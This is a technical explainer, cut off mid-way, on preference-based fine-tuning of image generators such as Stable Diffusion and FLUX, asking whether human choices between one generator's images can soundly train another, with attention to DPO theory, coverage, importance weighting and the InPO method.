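# Using preference feedback from one image generator to train another

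## How image generators are trained on human preferences

A text-to-image model turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. The well-known open models, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models or close relatives. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images from the web, which contains ugly pictures as well as good ones. They often add a second, much shorter stage to push the model towards pictures that people like. This stage uses records of people choosing between two images for the same prompt.

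Collecting such choices is expensive, so most researchers reuse a handful of public datasets. The people who made those choices mostly judged images from a few early models (the source generators), chiefly versions of Stable Diffusion. The model a researcher wants to improve (the target model) is often a different, newer one. Whether choices between one model's images are a sound guide for changing another model depends on how the training works.

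### Learning to remove noise

Training a diffusion model means corrupting real images and having a neural network learn to undo the corruption, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, explain in their survey. Write $x_0$ for a clean image and $c$ for its caption. For each training example the procedure picks a random time step $t$ between 0 and $T$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape as the image, and mixes the two:

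$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ follow a fixed schedule that takes the image from nearly intact at small $t$ to almost pure noise at $t = T$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, estimates the noise from the noisy image, the time step and the caption. The denoising error is the squared distance between the estimate and the actual noise, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make this error small on average.

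To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a clean image is left. The network receives the prompt at every step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed representation of the image (a "latent") instead of pixels, which saves much computation.

A low denoising error on an image roughly means that the model gives that image a high probability. The error, averaged over time steps with suitable weights, gives only a lower bound on the log-probability. The exact probability can't be computed in practice, because that would require summing over every path the model could take from noise to that image. Preference methods that need a probability therefore use the denoising error instead.

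The simplest way to use human choices is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researcher keeps the images that people chose, discards the others, and carries on with ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x_0^w),\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[ w(t)\, \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c)\|^2 \right]$$

Here $x_0^w$ is a chosen image, $x_t^w$ is the same image with noise added, $w(t)$ is a weight for each noise level (often a constant), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, time steps and noise. This loss includes no comparison, so SFT pulls the target model towards the chosen images whether or not they are better than what the target already makes.

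### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair keeps the comparison. It consists of a prompt $c$, the image that the person preferred (the winner, $x_0^w$) and the one that the person passed over (the loser, $x_0^l$). To get from such pairs to a number that training can push up, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each image has a hidden score $r(x_0, c)$, its reward, and that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

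$$P(x_0^w \succ x_0^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_0^w, c) - r(x_0^l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two images with equal rewards each win half the time. An image whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every image for a given prompt doesn't change these chances.

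A reward model is a network $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, that estimates these scores. Researchers train it to score winners above losers by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x_0^w,c) - r_\phi(x_0^l,c))$ over many pairs. Papers on image reward models write this loss in different ways, some as a divergence between the human choice and the predicted choice. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) shows algebraically that the common versions reduce to the same expression.

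A known weakness of the Bradley-Terry model is that it forces preferences into a single ranking. If A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that real preferences can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, especially when the choices come from different groups of people.

With a reward in hand, the goal of training is to make images that score well without wandering too far from the starting model:

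$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}\big[r(x_0, c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big)$$

In this formula, $p_\theta(x_0|c)$ is the probability that the target model produces image $x_0$ for prompt $c$. The reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $p_\theta$ has moved from $p_{\text{ref}}$ and is zero when the two are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty matters because a reward model is an imperfect proxy for human taste, and Lamba and colleagues warn that optimising hard against it can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the images get no better.

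In this objective, the images scored by the reward model come from the target model itself ($x_0 \sim p_\theta$). The people whose choices trained the reward model may have looked at quite different images, but their choices affect the target model only through $r$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), first developed for language models, removes that intermediate step. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, write as

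$$p^*(x_0|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(c)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $c$ add up to one. The ideal model, then, is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. An image that the reference model would almost never produce remains rare unless its reward is large in proportion to $\beta$. Solving for the reward gives

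$$r(x_0,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x_0|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(c)$ in practice, but it is the same for both images of a pair, and Bradley-Terry only looks at the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the trainable $p_\theta$ in the place of the ideal $p^*$ leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x_0^w,\,x_0^l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_0^w|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w|c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_0^l|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l|c)}\right)\right]$$

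DPO-style methods need no separate reward model, and they train on stored preference pairs, so the target model doesn't have to generate images during training. In reinforcement learning terms, images from the current target model are on-policy data and images from anywhere else are off-policy data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ViPO* that DPO-style methods suit large-scale work because they can train on stored off-policy pairs, while on-policy methods have to keep generating new samples.

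### Diffusion-DPO

The DPO loss needs the probability of an image, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) avoids computing it, using a derivation that many later papers restate. The derivation first replaces the single image with the whole path from noise to image, $x_T, \dots, x_0$, and replaces the KL divergence between images with the KL divergence between paths, which is an upper bound on it. Jensen's inequality then allows training on one randomly chosen step of the path at a time. Sampling paths by running the model backwards would still be slow, so the last approximation is to add noise to the stored images with the ordinary forward process.

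For each image of the pair, define the change in denoising error relative to the reference model:

$$\Delta^w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2$$

$$\Delta^l = \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$ are the noises added to the winner and the loser, and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen network of the reference model. The loss is then

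$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x_0^w,\,x_0^l),\,t,\,\epsilon^w,\,\epsilon^l}\Big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)\,(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)\big)\Big]$$

$T$ is the number of noise steps, and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda_t = a_t^2/b_t^2$. Researchers usually include both factors in $\beta$, which helps explain why published values look so large. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a close variant of Diffusion-DPO, sets $\beta$ to 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

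At the start of training, the target and the reference are identical, so both changes are zero, the sigmoid gives one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the combined factor in front is 2,000 and that training lowers the error on the winner by 0.0005 and leaves the error on the loser unchanged. The sigmoid's input is then $+1$, its output is about 0.73, and the loss drops to about 0.31. The loss would be the same if the error on the winner *rose* by 0.001 and the error on the loser rose by 0.0015, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.

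Hu and colleagues treat the negative of each change in denoising error as an implicit reward, so an image scores higher the more the target improves on the reference at denoising it. In *ViPO*, Li and colleagues treat the objective as a two-way classification problem in which the model predicts the winner of each pair. The gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the actual winner, so pairs it already classifies correctly with high confidence have little effect on training.

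### The public datasets

The pairs come mostly from two families of datasets. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a web app where volunteers typed their own prompts. The app showed two images, and the user clicked on the better one or declared a tie. A newly generated image then replaced the rejected one. Because the preferred image was reused in the next pair, the second version of the dataset holds only 928,068 images for 959,040 pairs, whereas pairs of entirely new images would have required almost two million.

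The other family is the Human Preference Dataset (HPD). For the second version, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, most of them to rank images and a few to check the rankings. The prompts came from photo captions and from a collection of user-written prompts from which ChatGPT had removed style words. In the training set, one person ranked each group of four images, which all came from different sources. Each ranking yields six pairs, so the 107,515 groups give 645,090 pairs. A separate test set brings the total to 798,090 pairs.

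In the table below, the counts come from Li and colleagues' *ViPO*, and the generators come from the papers that introduced each dataset.

| Dataset | Source generators | Resolution (pixels) | Prompts | Images | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 (training part) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2; also real photographs | 480–640 | 103,700 | 430,060 | 645,090 |
| Pick-a-Pic v1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, variants of Stable Diffusion XL | 512–768 | 37,523 | 623,694 | 583,747 |
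| Pick-a-Pic v2 | As v1, though descriptions differ | 512–768 | 58,960 | 928,068 | 959,040 (851,293 without ties) |
| HPDv3 | The HPDv2 images, Midjourney, FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Diffusion XL, Kolors, HunyuanDiT and others; also real photographs | 256–1024 | 202,274 | 1,088,274 | 1.17 million |

Pick-a-Pic v2 matters most because researchers who compare preference methods on Stable Diffusion nearly always train on it. Diffusion-DPO needs a winner in each pair, so they drop the ties. Lu and colleagues report that this removes about 12% of the pairs (the totals in the table suggest a little over 11%) and leaves 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. *FestDPO*, a paper from September 2026, reports the same pair and prompt counts, so this version has stayed in use for years. Kirstain and colleagues kept the ties when they trained the PickScore reward model on the first version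 of Pick-a-Pic, using a training target of 50% for each image in a tied pair.

Papers disagree about which models made the Pick-a-Pic images. Lu and colleagues and *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) both name Dreamlike and SDXL-beta, an early version of Stable Diffusion XL, and both refer to the original Diffusion-DPO paper. *FestDPO* (2026) gives the longer list from the original Pick-a-Pic paper, which includes Stable Diffusion 2.1. *Linear-DPO* (2026) describes the sources as early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. This last description is more accurate than it seems, because Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first version of the dataset certainly included images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, since Kirstain and colleagues report head-to-head choices between it and Dreamlike (users usually preferred Dreamlike). All three descriptions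 agree that the images date from 2023 or earlier and come from the Stable Diffusion family.

Some prompts are also repeated far more often than others. Wu and colleagues calculated that prompts occurring more than fifty times make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic (evidently its first version) but account for 34.9% of the examples.

HPDv3 is the main attempt to bring public data on human choices up to date, and it includes images from two of the newer target models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. By Ma and colleagues' counts, these two models together supply about 98,000 of its 1.09 million images, or 9%, while images carried over from HPDv2 and images from Midjourney make up about 61%. More recent collections such as the one in *ViPO* use newer generators throughout, but vision-language models, not people, label their pairs.

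The datasets also differ in how they pair images. The two images in an HPDv2 pair always come from different sources, and the newly generated pairs in HPDv3 compare images from different models. Pick-a-Pic also includes pairs made by a single model, for instance with different guidance scales, which control how strongly the prompt influences the image. When the two images come from different models, a person's choice partly reflects differences between those models.

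### The target models and the metrics

A few target models recur throughout this research. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), from 2022, is still the standard test model because it is small and takes little compute to train. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), from 2023, is larger and works at a higher resolution. Both predict noise, as described above. Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), its successor SD3.5 and the FLUX models from Black Forest Labs use a transformer network and a related technique called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction that leads from noise to image. Diffusion-DPO can also be applied to these newer models. Li and colleagues note that most diffusion and flow-matching losses fit the same weighted form, and *Linear-DPO* uses Diffusion-DPO as a baseline on SD3 Medium.

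Researchers mostly use automatic metrics to check whether training helped, and several of these metrics are themselves reward models. The scores in the next table come from *FlowCPO* (2026), which evaluated three of the image generators once each, before any preference training.

| Metric | What it measures | SDXL | SD3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | How likely a Pick-a-Pic user is to choose the image for this prompt | 22.42 | 22.91 | 22.84 |
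| HPS (here v2.1) | How likely the HPD annotators are to choose it | 0.280 | 0.288 | 0.274 |
| ImageReward | How highly annotators would rate it for the prompt, learned from their comparisons of Stable Diffusion images | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Aesthetic score | How attractive people would find it, with the prompt left out | 5.60 | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| CLIP score | How closely image and prompt match according to CLIP, a general image-and-text model | 0.287 | 0.289 | 0.295 |
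| GenEval | How often the requested objects appear with the right number, colour and position | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Only GenEval has a natural scale, from 0 to 1. HPS exists in several versions, and some papers multiply it by 100. Numerically small differences can separate generations of models. The metrics also rank models differently, with SDXL scoring above FLUX.1-dev on HPS but below it on the other five.

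### From Dreamlike to FLUX

For one pair in Pick-a-Pic, a user typed a prompt in 2023, the app returned two pictures from Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, and the user clicked on the left one. A researcher could technically use this pair to train FLUX.1-dev with Diffusion-DPO. The dataset stores ordinary picture files, so the researcher can resize the two images, compress them with FLUX's own encoder, add noise and compute the four errors in the loss.

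The click shows that one person preferred one Dreamlike picture to another. Nobody compared either picture with the one FLUX would have made for the same prompt. The person may have chosen the left picture because its hands had five fingers, which is desirable in any model's pictures and which FLUX may already get right. But the dataset does not record the reason, and the loss acts on every difference between the two pictures, including the hands, lighting and skin texture.

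Both pictures may also be very different from anything FLUX would produce, which is called reference mismatch. The theory does not obviously cover this case. Lu and colleagues' method assumes that the reference model generated the pairs, but they concede that Pick-a-Pic v2 does not meet this condition for the models they train, SD1.5 and SDXL. The mismatch is presumably greater for FLUX. *Linear-DPO* avoids the problem for SD3 Medium by training it on part of HPDv3, which includes images from SD3 Medium. A researcher who has only the Dreamlike pair needs to know whether training on it can teach FLUX what people like in a picture, or whether the pair mostly records which Dreamlike pictures were better than others.

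## The view that the images come from the wrong generator

The simplest answer is that the Dreamlike pair is a poor guide for FLUX because FLUX made neither picture. Lu and colleagues defend a version of this view in the supplement to their InPO paper, warning that using data from Stable Diffusion variants on other models, such as Midjourney or DALL·E 3, may cause reference mismatch. They expect training conflicts because the models were first trained on different images. They also suspect that feedback on one model's pictures misses finer preferences that matter for another's.

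All of this is conjecture, because Lu and colleagues trained only SD1.5 and SDXL, which are closely related to the generators that produced the Pick-a-Pic images. Outside researchers can't fine-tune Midjourney or DALL·E 3 because the companies keep the weights private. Still, both kinds of damage are plausible.

The source generator's look could cause a training conflict. Diffusion-DPO lowers the error on the winner relative to the loser. When both pictures come from Dreamlike, they share its general look, and the effect of that look should mostly cancel when the loss subtracts the change in error on one picture from the change on the other. It doesn't cancel if the pictures come from different generators, as in HPDv2. If an annotator preferred a DALL·E 2 picture to a Stable Diffusion 1.4 picture for its composition, the loss also pushes the target towards DALL·E 2's colours and textures,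 even if the target's own are better.

Preference data can miss a generator's faults because annotators react only to faults in the images they see. If FLUX tends to give people waxy skin and the 2023 models did not, no amount of feedback on the 2023 models' images will discourage waxy skin.

### Why the source can drop out of the theory

An obvious objection is that DPO seems designed for other models' data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a paper on language models, lists as an advantage of DPO that it does not rely on how the samples were generated, which makes it appealing when another model wrote the responses. The mathematics supports this claim under two conditions.

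Suppose that for some prompt the source generator makes image $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$, that each pair consists of two independent draws, and that an unlimited number of people vote on every pair. Write $P(x \succ x')$ for the share who prefer $x$ to $x'$, and $Q_\theta(x \succ x')$ for the share that the DPO formula predicts from the target's and the reference's probabilities. The loss for that prompt is then

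$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x,\,x'} \mu(x)\,\mu(x')\, P(x \succ x') \log Q_\theta(x \succ x')$$

Each pair adds least to the loss when the prediction $Q_\theta$ equals the actual share $P$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the ideal model $p^*$, which is the reference reweighted by reward, achieves this for every pair at once. The source of the images only determines how much weight each pair gets. These weights make no difference when one model minimizes the loss on every pair, so pairs from Dreamlike lead to the same model as pairs from FLUX.

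The argument needs $\mu(x)$ to be positive for every image the target could make, since otherwise some pairs vanish from the sum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when both the source and the reference give every possible output some probability, DPO has exactly one optimum. At that optimum, for every image $x$,

$$\sum_{x'} \mu(x)\,\mu(x')\,\big(P(x \succ x') - Q_\theta(x \succ x')\big) = 0$$

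$\mu$ has no effect if the predictions can match the votes exactly, because every term is then zero. Otherwise, the errors only have to cancel out across the terms, and the source of the images determines how they cancel.

One example is a cycle of preferences in which image A beats B in 80% of votes, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. If the source generator makes all three images equally often, DPO gives them equal rewards and so predicts 50% for each pair. If the source makes A and B 45% of the time each, and C only 10%, DPO predicts that A beats B 71% of the time. The voters are the same in both cases, but the resulting models differ because the second source rarely makes C. Hu and colleagues' complaint that human preferences may contain such cycles is therefore also a reason to ask which generator made the pairs.

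### What missing pairs leave open

Missing coverage is probably the larger problem. Suppose a target can make only four images for a certain prompt. It makes A and B, which stand for the Dreamlike pictures, once in a thousand times each, and C and D almost half the time each. The data compare only A with B, and 90% of people prefer A.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
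| Small change | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Large change | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |

With $\beta = 1$, the small change fits the data perfectly, so the loss can go no lower. A is 1.8 times as likely as under the reference and B is 0.2 times as likely, which makes the predicted preference for A $1.8/(1.8+0.2) = 0.9$. But the change affects fewer than one in a thousand of the pictures the model makes, and the model has learned nothing about whether people prefer C or D.

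The large change fits equally well. A is now 450 times as likely as under the reference and B is 50 times as likely, which again gives 0.9. But this model makes A or B half the time and never makes D, although nobody said anything against D. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) contains a general proof of this. If a model minimises the DPO loss, it still does so after its probabilities for all the outputs in the data are multiplied by one common factor and the remaining probability is spread over the other outputs in any way.

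The objective from which DPO is derived would distinguish these two models because it penalizes KL divergence from the reference. That divergence is about 0.0007 for the small change and about 2.9 for the large one. DPO loses this distinction because it compares the target with the reference only on images in the data.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes this point for language models. It describes a case with three possible responses, only two of which the reference model ever produces. A DPO-trained model can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite. A reinforcement-learning method that draws samples from the model during training would incur the KL penalty for that third response.

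Song and colleagues say a source covers a model if no output is more than $C$ times as likely under the model as under the source. DPO needs this to hold for every model that training could return. If it does, the trained model falls short of the ideal by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the data. This guarantee disappears if the model can make an output that the source never makes.

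They tested the diagnosis by adding to ordinary DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own unlabelled outputs. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. So how the model behaves outside the data matters in practice, at least for text. But the analysis assumes that the pairs come from the reference model itself, so coverage can be poor even without another generator, though using one should usually make it worse.

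With real data, the loss constrains the model even less, because most pairs get a single vote. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, for a finite set of such pairs, a model minimises the DPO loss if it gives every loser zero probability and every winner some probability, however small. If one user chose A over B once, the loss is lowest when the model never produces B, even if it also produces A less often than before. The result does not strictly apply to Pick-a-Pic, where an image that wins one pair can lose the next, because no model can give the same image both zero and nonzero probability.

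### Coverage of features

Taken literally, the coverage argument would rule out every preference dataset. Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 14 pairs per prompt after ties are removed, while a diffusion model can make a practically unlimited number of different pictures for each prompt. Even if FLUX itself had made all the pairs, almost none of its later pictures would match one in the data. Preference training plainly works to some extent, so this standard is too strict.

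It works because a neural network doesn't store a separate probability for every image. The same parameters produce all its pictures, so a change that makes A more likely than B also affects C and D. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose probabilities depend on a few features of each response. Their example has three equally likely responses, and the second lies halfway between the other two in its features. Suppose (the percentages are invented) that the data compare only the first two and that 73% of people prefer the second, which is a reward gap of 1. The third response differs from the first in the same way as the second does, but by twice as much. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the first response 9% of the time, the second 24% and the third 67%. The third response has doubled in probability without appearing in any comparison, while the second has fallen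 from 33% to 24% even though people preferred it.

Extrapolation is the most promising way for a Dreamlike pair to help train FLUX. If Dreamlike and FLUX represent "hands with five fingers" similarly in their pictures, clicks on Dreamlike pictures can improve the hands in FLUX pictures. But extrapolation can also go wrong. If users preferred more contrast in flat-looking Dreamlike pictures, adding contrast may spoil a FLUX picture that already has enough.

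*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of coverage that fits this case better. It is based on how much a model's outputs vary in each direction, where a direction is a feature or a combination of features. The coverage number $C$ is the smallest factor that, multiplied by the variance of the source's outputs, gives at least the variance of the ideal model's outputs in every direction. Dreamlike pictures vary a lot in hand quality, so they cover that direction well. If they hardly vary in how waxy the skin looks, $C$ is large, however many pictures of people the dataset contains.

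Kim and colleagues then prove a lower bound. With $n$ pairs from a fixed source, any method of learning from them has a worst-case error of at least the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$. A source with $C = 100$ therefore needs about a hundred times as many pairs as one with $C = 1$ for the same accuracy. They state the bound for pairs from the starting model and remark that, if another language model wrote the responses, that model's coverage should take its place. This is the closest thing to a theorem behind Lu and colleagues' conjecture. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and it concerns the worst case, so it can't tell anyone how much Pick-a-Pic costs FLUX. (Kim and colleagues also show that fresh samples from the model in training improve coverage as training goes on, which matters for the later question of whether the feedback must come from the target.)

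Experiments on language models suggest that narrow coverage can make even good data less useful. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes using IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, to train a model on pairs from a strong model that had already gone through 4,000 steps of preference training. According to the theory, the new model should have improved on the one that generated the data, but it barely did. The paper's explanation is that the theory requires the source to cover all possible responses, whereas a real source covers only a small part of them.

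*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), also on language models, instead finds that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, and that better ones help whatever the quality of the rejected ones. The Pick-a-Pic images come from other generators and are also older and probably worse than those a target like FLUX produces. If training FLUX on them gives disappointing results, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the different generators and how much to image quality.

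### Reweighting the samples

If the trouble is that the images come from the wrong distribution, statistics has a standard correction. Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another by giving each sample a weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x)\right]$$

Under importance sampling, an image that the source generator makes ten times as often as the target does counts for a tenth as much. *SDPO* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds this weighting to DPO, creating importance-sampled DPO for preference training of diffusion models, mainly for video.

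In principle the weight should be $p_\theta(x_0|c)/q(x_0|c)$, the target's probability of making the stored image divided by the source's. Nobody can compute either number for a diffusion model. Yang and colleagues therefore use a ratio for a single denoising step:

$$w(t) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t, c)}{q(x_{t-1}|x_0, x_t)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the stored image with noise added, and $x_{t-1}$ is a slightly cleaner version of it. The denominator is the probability of that cleaner version under the ordinary noising process, given the stored image $x_0$. The numerator is the probability the target assigns to it without being given $x_0$. A ratio near one means the target's next step matches the step back toward the stored image.

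This weight measures how well the target denoises a particular image at a particular noise level, and doesn't include the source generator's probabilities. An image from a very different generator will tend to get a low weight, but so might one of the target's own images if it is full of fine detail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the weights are proxies.

They found that the weight depends strongly on the time step. On a scale where $t = 0$ is a clean image and $t = 1000$ is almost pure noise, the weight is very low near $t = 0$, rises with $t$, and levels off at about one between $t = 500$ and $t = 600$. A likely reason is that the final denoising steps tolerate little error, so even a small difference in fine detail makes the ratio drop sharply.

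Training also differed across these ranges. Yang and colleagues tracked the probability the model gave to winners and losers during ordinary Diffusion-DPO. For $t$ between 0 and 100, both probabilities fluctuated and often fell together. Between 900 and 1000, both rose but stayed close to each other, so the model could learn little from comparing them. The winners' probability rose clearly and steadily above the losers' only between 500 and 600.

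They propose two methods on this basis. The simpler one, DPO-C&M (for clipping and masking), multiplies the loss for each pair and time step by $w(t)$, limited to a range around one, say from $1-\eta$ to $1+\eta$. This reduces the influence of steps at which the target and the noising process disagree. Importance-sampled DPO puts a weight inside the sigmoid instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tilde{w}\,\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}|x^w_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}|x^w_t)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}|x^l_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}|x^l_t)}\right]\right)\right]$$

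The factor $\tilde{w}$ is the larger of $1/w$ for the winner and $1/w$ for the loser, limited to the same narrow range. The inverse appears because the derivation solves the reweighted objective for the reward, as DPO does, which moves the weight to the other side of the equation. Both images need the same factor because the constant $\log Z(c)$ cancels only if their weights are equal.

Yang and colleagues argue that the factor protects the winner, because $1/w$ grows when the target's probability for the winner falls, and this slows any further decline. The effect on pairs from another generator is less clear. While the target and the reference are still identical, a larger factor inside the sigmoid makes the update larger, so a pair that the target finds unlikely initially produces a slightly larger update. The paper is also inconsistent about the formula. The main text multiplies by the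 factor, as above, but the last formula of the appendix derivation divides by it, although the steps before it support multiplication.

The results are good, particularly for long training. The table gives total scores for the video generator CogVideoX-2B on VBench, a video benchmark with 16 measures of quality and faithfulness to the prompt. CogVideoX-2B scored 80.91 before preference training.

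| Method | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 81.16 | 67.28 |
| DPO-C&M | 81.37 | 81.46 |
| Importance-sampled DPO | 81.53 | 81.68 |

Annotators who ranked videos for 200 prompts put importance-sampled DPO first 67% of the time. Part of the benefit seems to come from avoiding the troublesome time steps. When Yang and colleagues restricted Diffusion-DPO to $t$ between 400 and 700, its scores became higher and steadier, although the model still collapsed eventually. The same restriction made almost no difference to importance-sampled DPO.

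However, these numbers are weak evidence about the effect of using the wrong generator, because CogVideoX-2B was trained on 10,000 pairs of videos it had made itself. Any mismatch arose because the model changed during training. In a separate run, Yang and colleagues used videos from a stronger generator, HunyuanVideo, as the winners and videos from CogVideoX-2B as the losers. Training became unstable. The probabilities of winners and losers fell together, with little gap between them early on, and the importance weights were lower than for the model's own samples.

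That run is the closest they come to Lu and colleagues' scenario, and it fits the conjecture. But every winner came from one model and every loser from the other, so the training may have rewarded resemblance to HunyuanVideo as much as quality. Yang and colleagues used these pairs mainly to study the course of training and give no VBench score for a model trained on them. It is still not known whether importance weighting would fix such a run.

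Their results on other models could suggest the opposite. For Wan2.1-1.3B, a flow-based video generator from a different developer, the VBench score rose from 84.26 to 84.41 with plain Diffusion-DPO and to 84.78 with importance-sampled DPO. The paper describes only one set of human-ranked videos, generated by CogVideoX-2B. If Yang and colleagues also used it for Wan2.1-1.3B, which they don't say, then feedback on one generator's videos slightly improved a quite different generator even without correction. In a small test on images, importance-sampled DPO raised SD1.5's ImageReward score from 0.04 to 0.38, compared with 0.27 for D3PO, an older preference method. That test doesn't settle the matter because it did not vary the source generator.

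Even exact weights would not provide feedback on images the source never makes. In the four-image example, suppose the source makes A and B half the time each. The target makes each of them once in a thousand times, so the correct weight for each is 0.002 and the pair almost drops out of training. This correctly reflects how little A and B matter to the target, but it provides no information about C and D. If the weight were limited to between, say, 0.8 and 1.2, the pair would still count for 0.8, four hundred times its correct weight. Such limits keep training stable, but they give up most of the correction where the mismatch is greatest.

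### Looking for the target's own noise

Lu and colleagues' method, InPO, changes the noise rather than the weight of each pair. Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to a stored picture, but from that starting point the target model might have produced a completely different picture, especially if another model made the stored one. InPO looks for a noisy latent from which the target would itself produce roughly the stored picture.

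To define such a latent, take the target's best guess at the clean image after a single denoising step:

$$x_0(t) = \frac{x_t - b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{a_t}$$

The aim is to find an $x_t$ for which this guess is close to the stored image $x_0$. That requires noise $\delta_t$ with an unusual property. When one mixes it into the picture, the network's estimate must be exactly that noise:

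$$\delta_t = \epsilon_\theta(a_t\, x_0(t) + b_t\, \delta_t,\; t,\; c)$$

The unknown appears on both sides of the equation, inside a large neural network, so solving the equation directly takes too much computation. Lu and colleagues approximate the solution with DDIM inversion. DDIM generates images by a process in which the starting noise fully determines the picture, so the process can be run approximately backwards, from picture to noise.

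1. Take the stored winner and run DDIM backwards with the current target up to time $t$, normally in ten steps and without the prompt. This gives the noise $\delta_t$ and a slightly altered clean picture $x_0(t)$.
2. Combine them into the noisy latent $x_t = a_t\, x_0(t) + b_t\, \delta_t$.
3. Work out the noise that $x_t$ would have to contain for the clean picture to be exactly the stored winner, $\tau_t = (x_t - a_t\, x_0)/b_t$.
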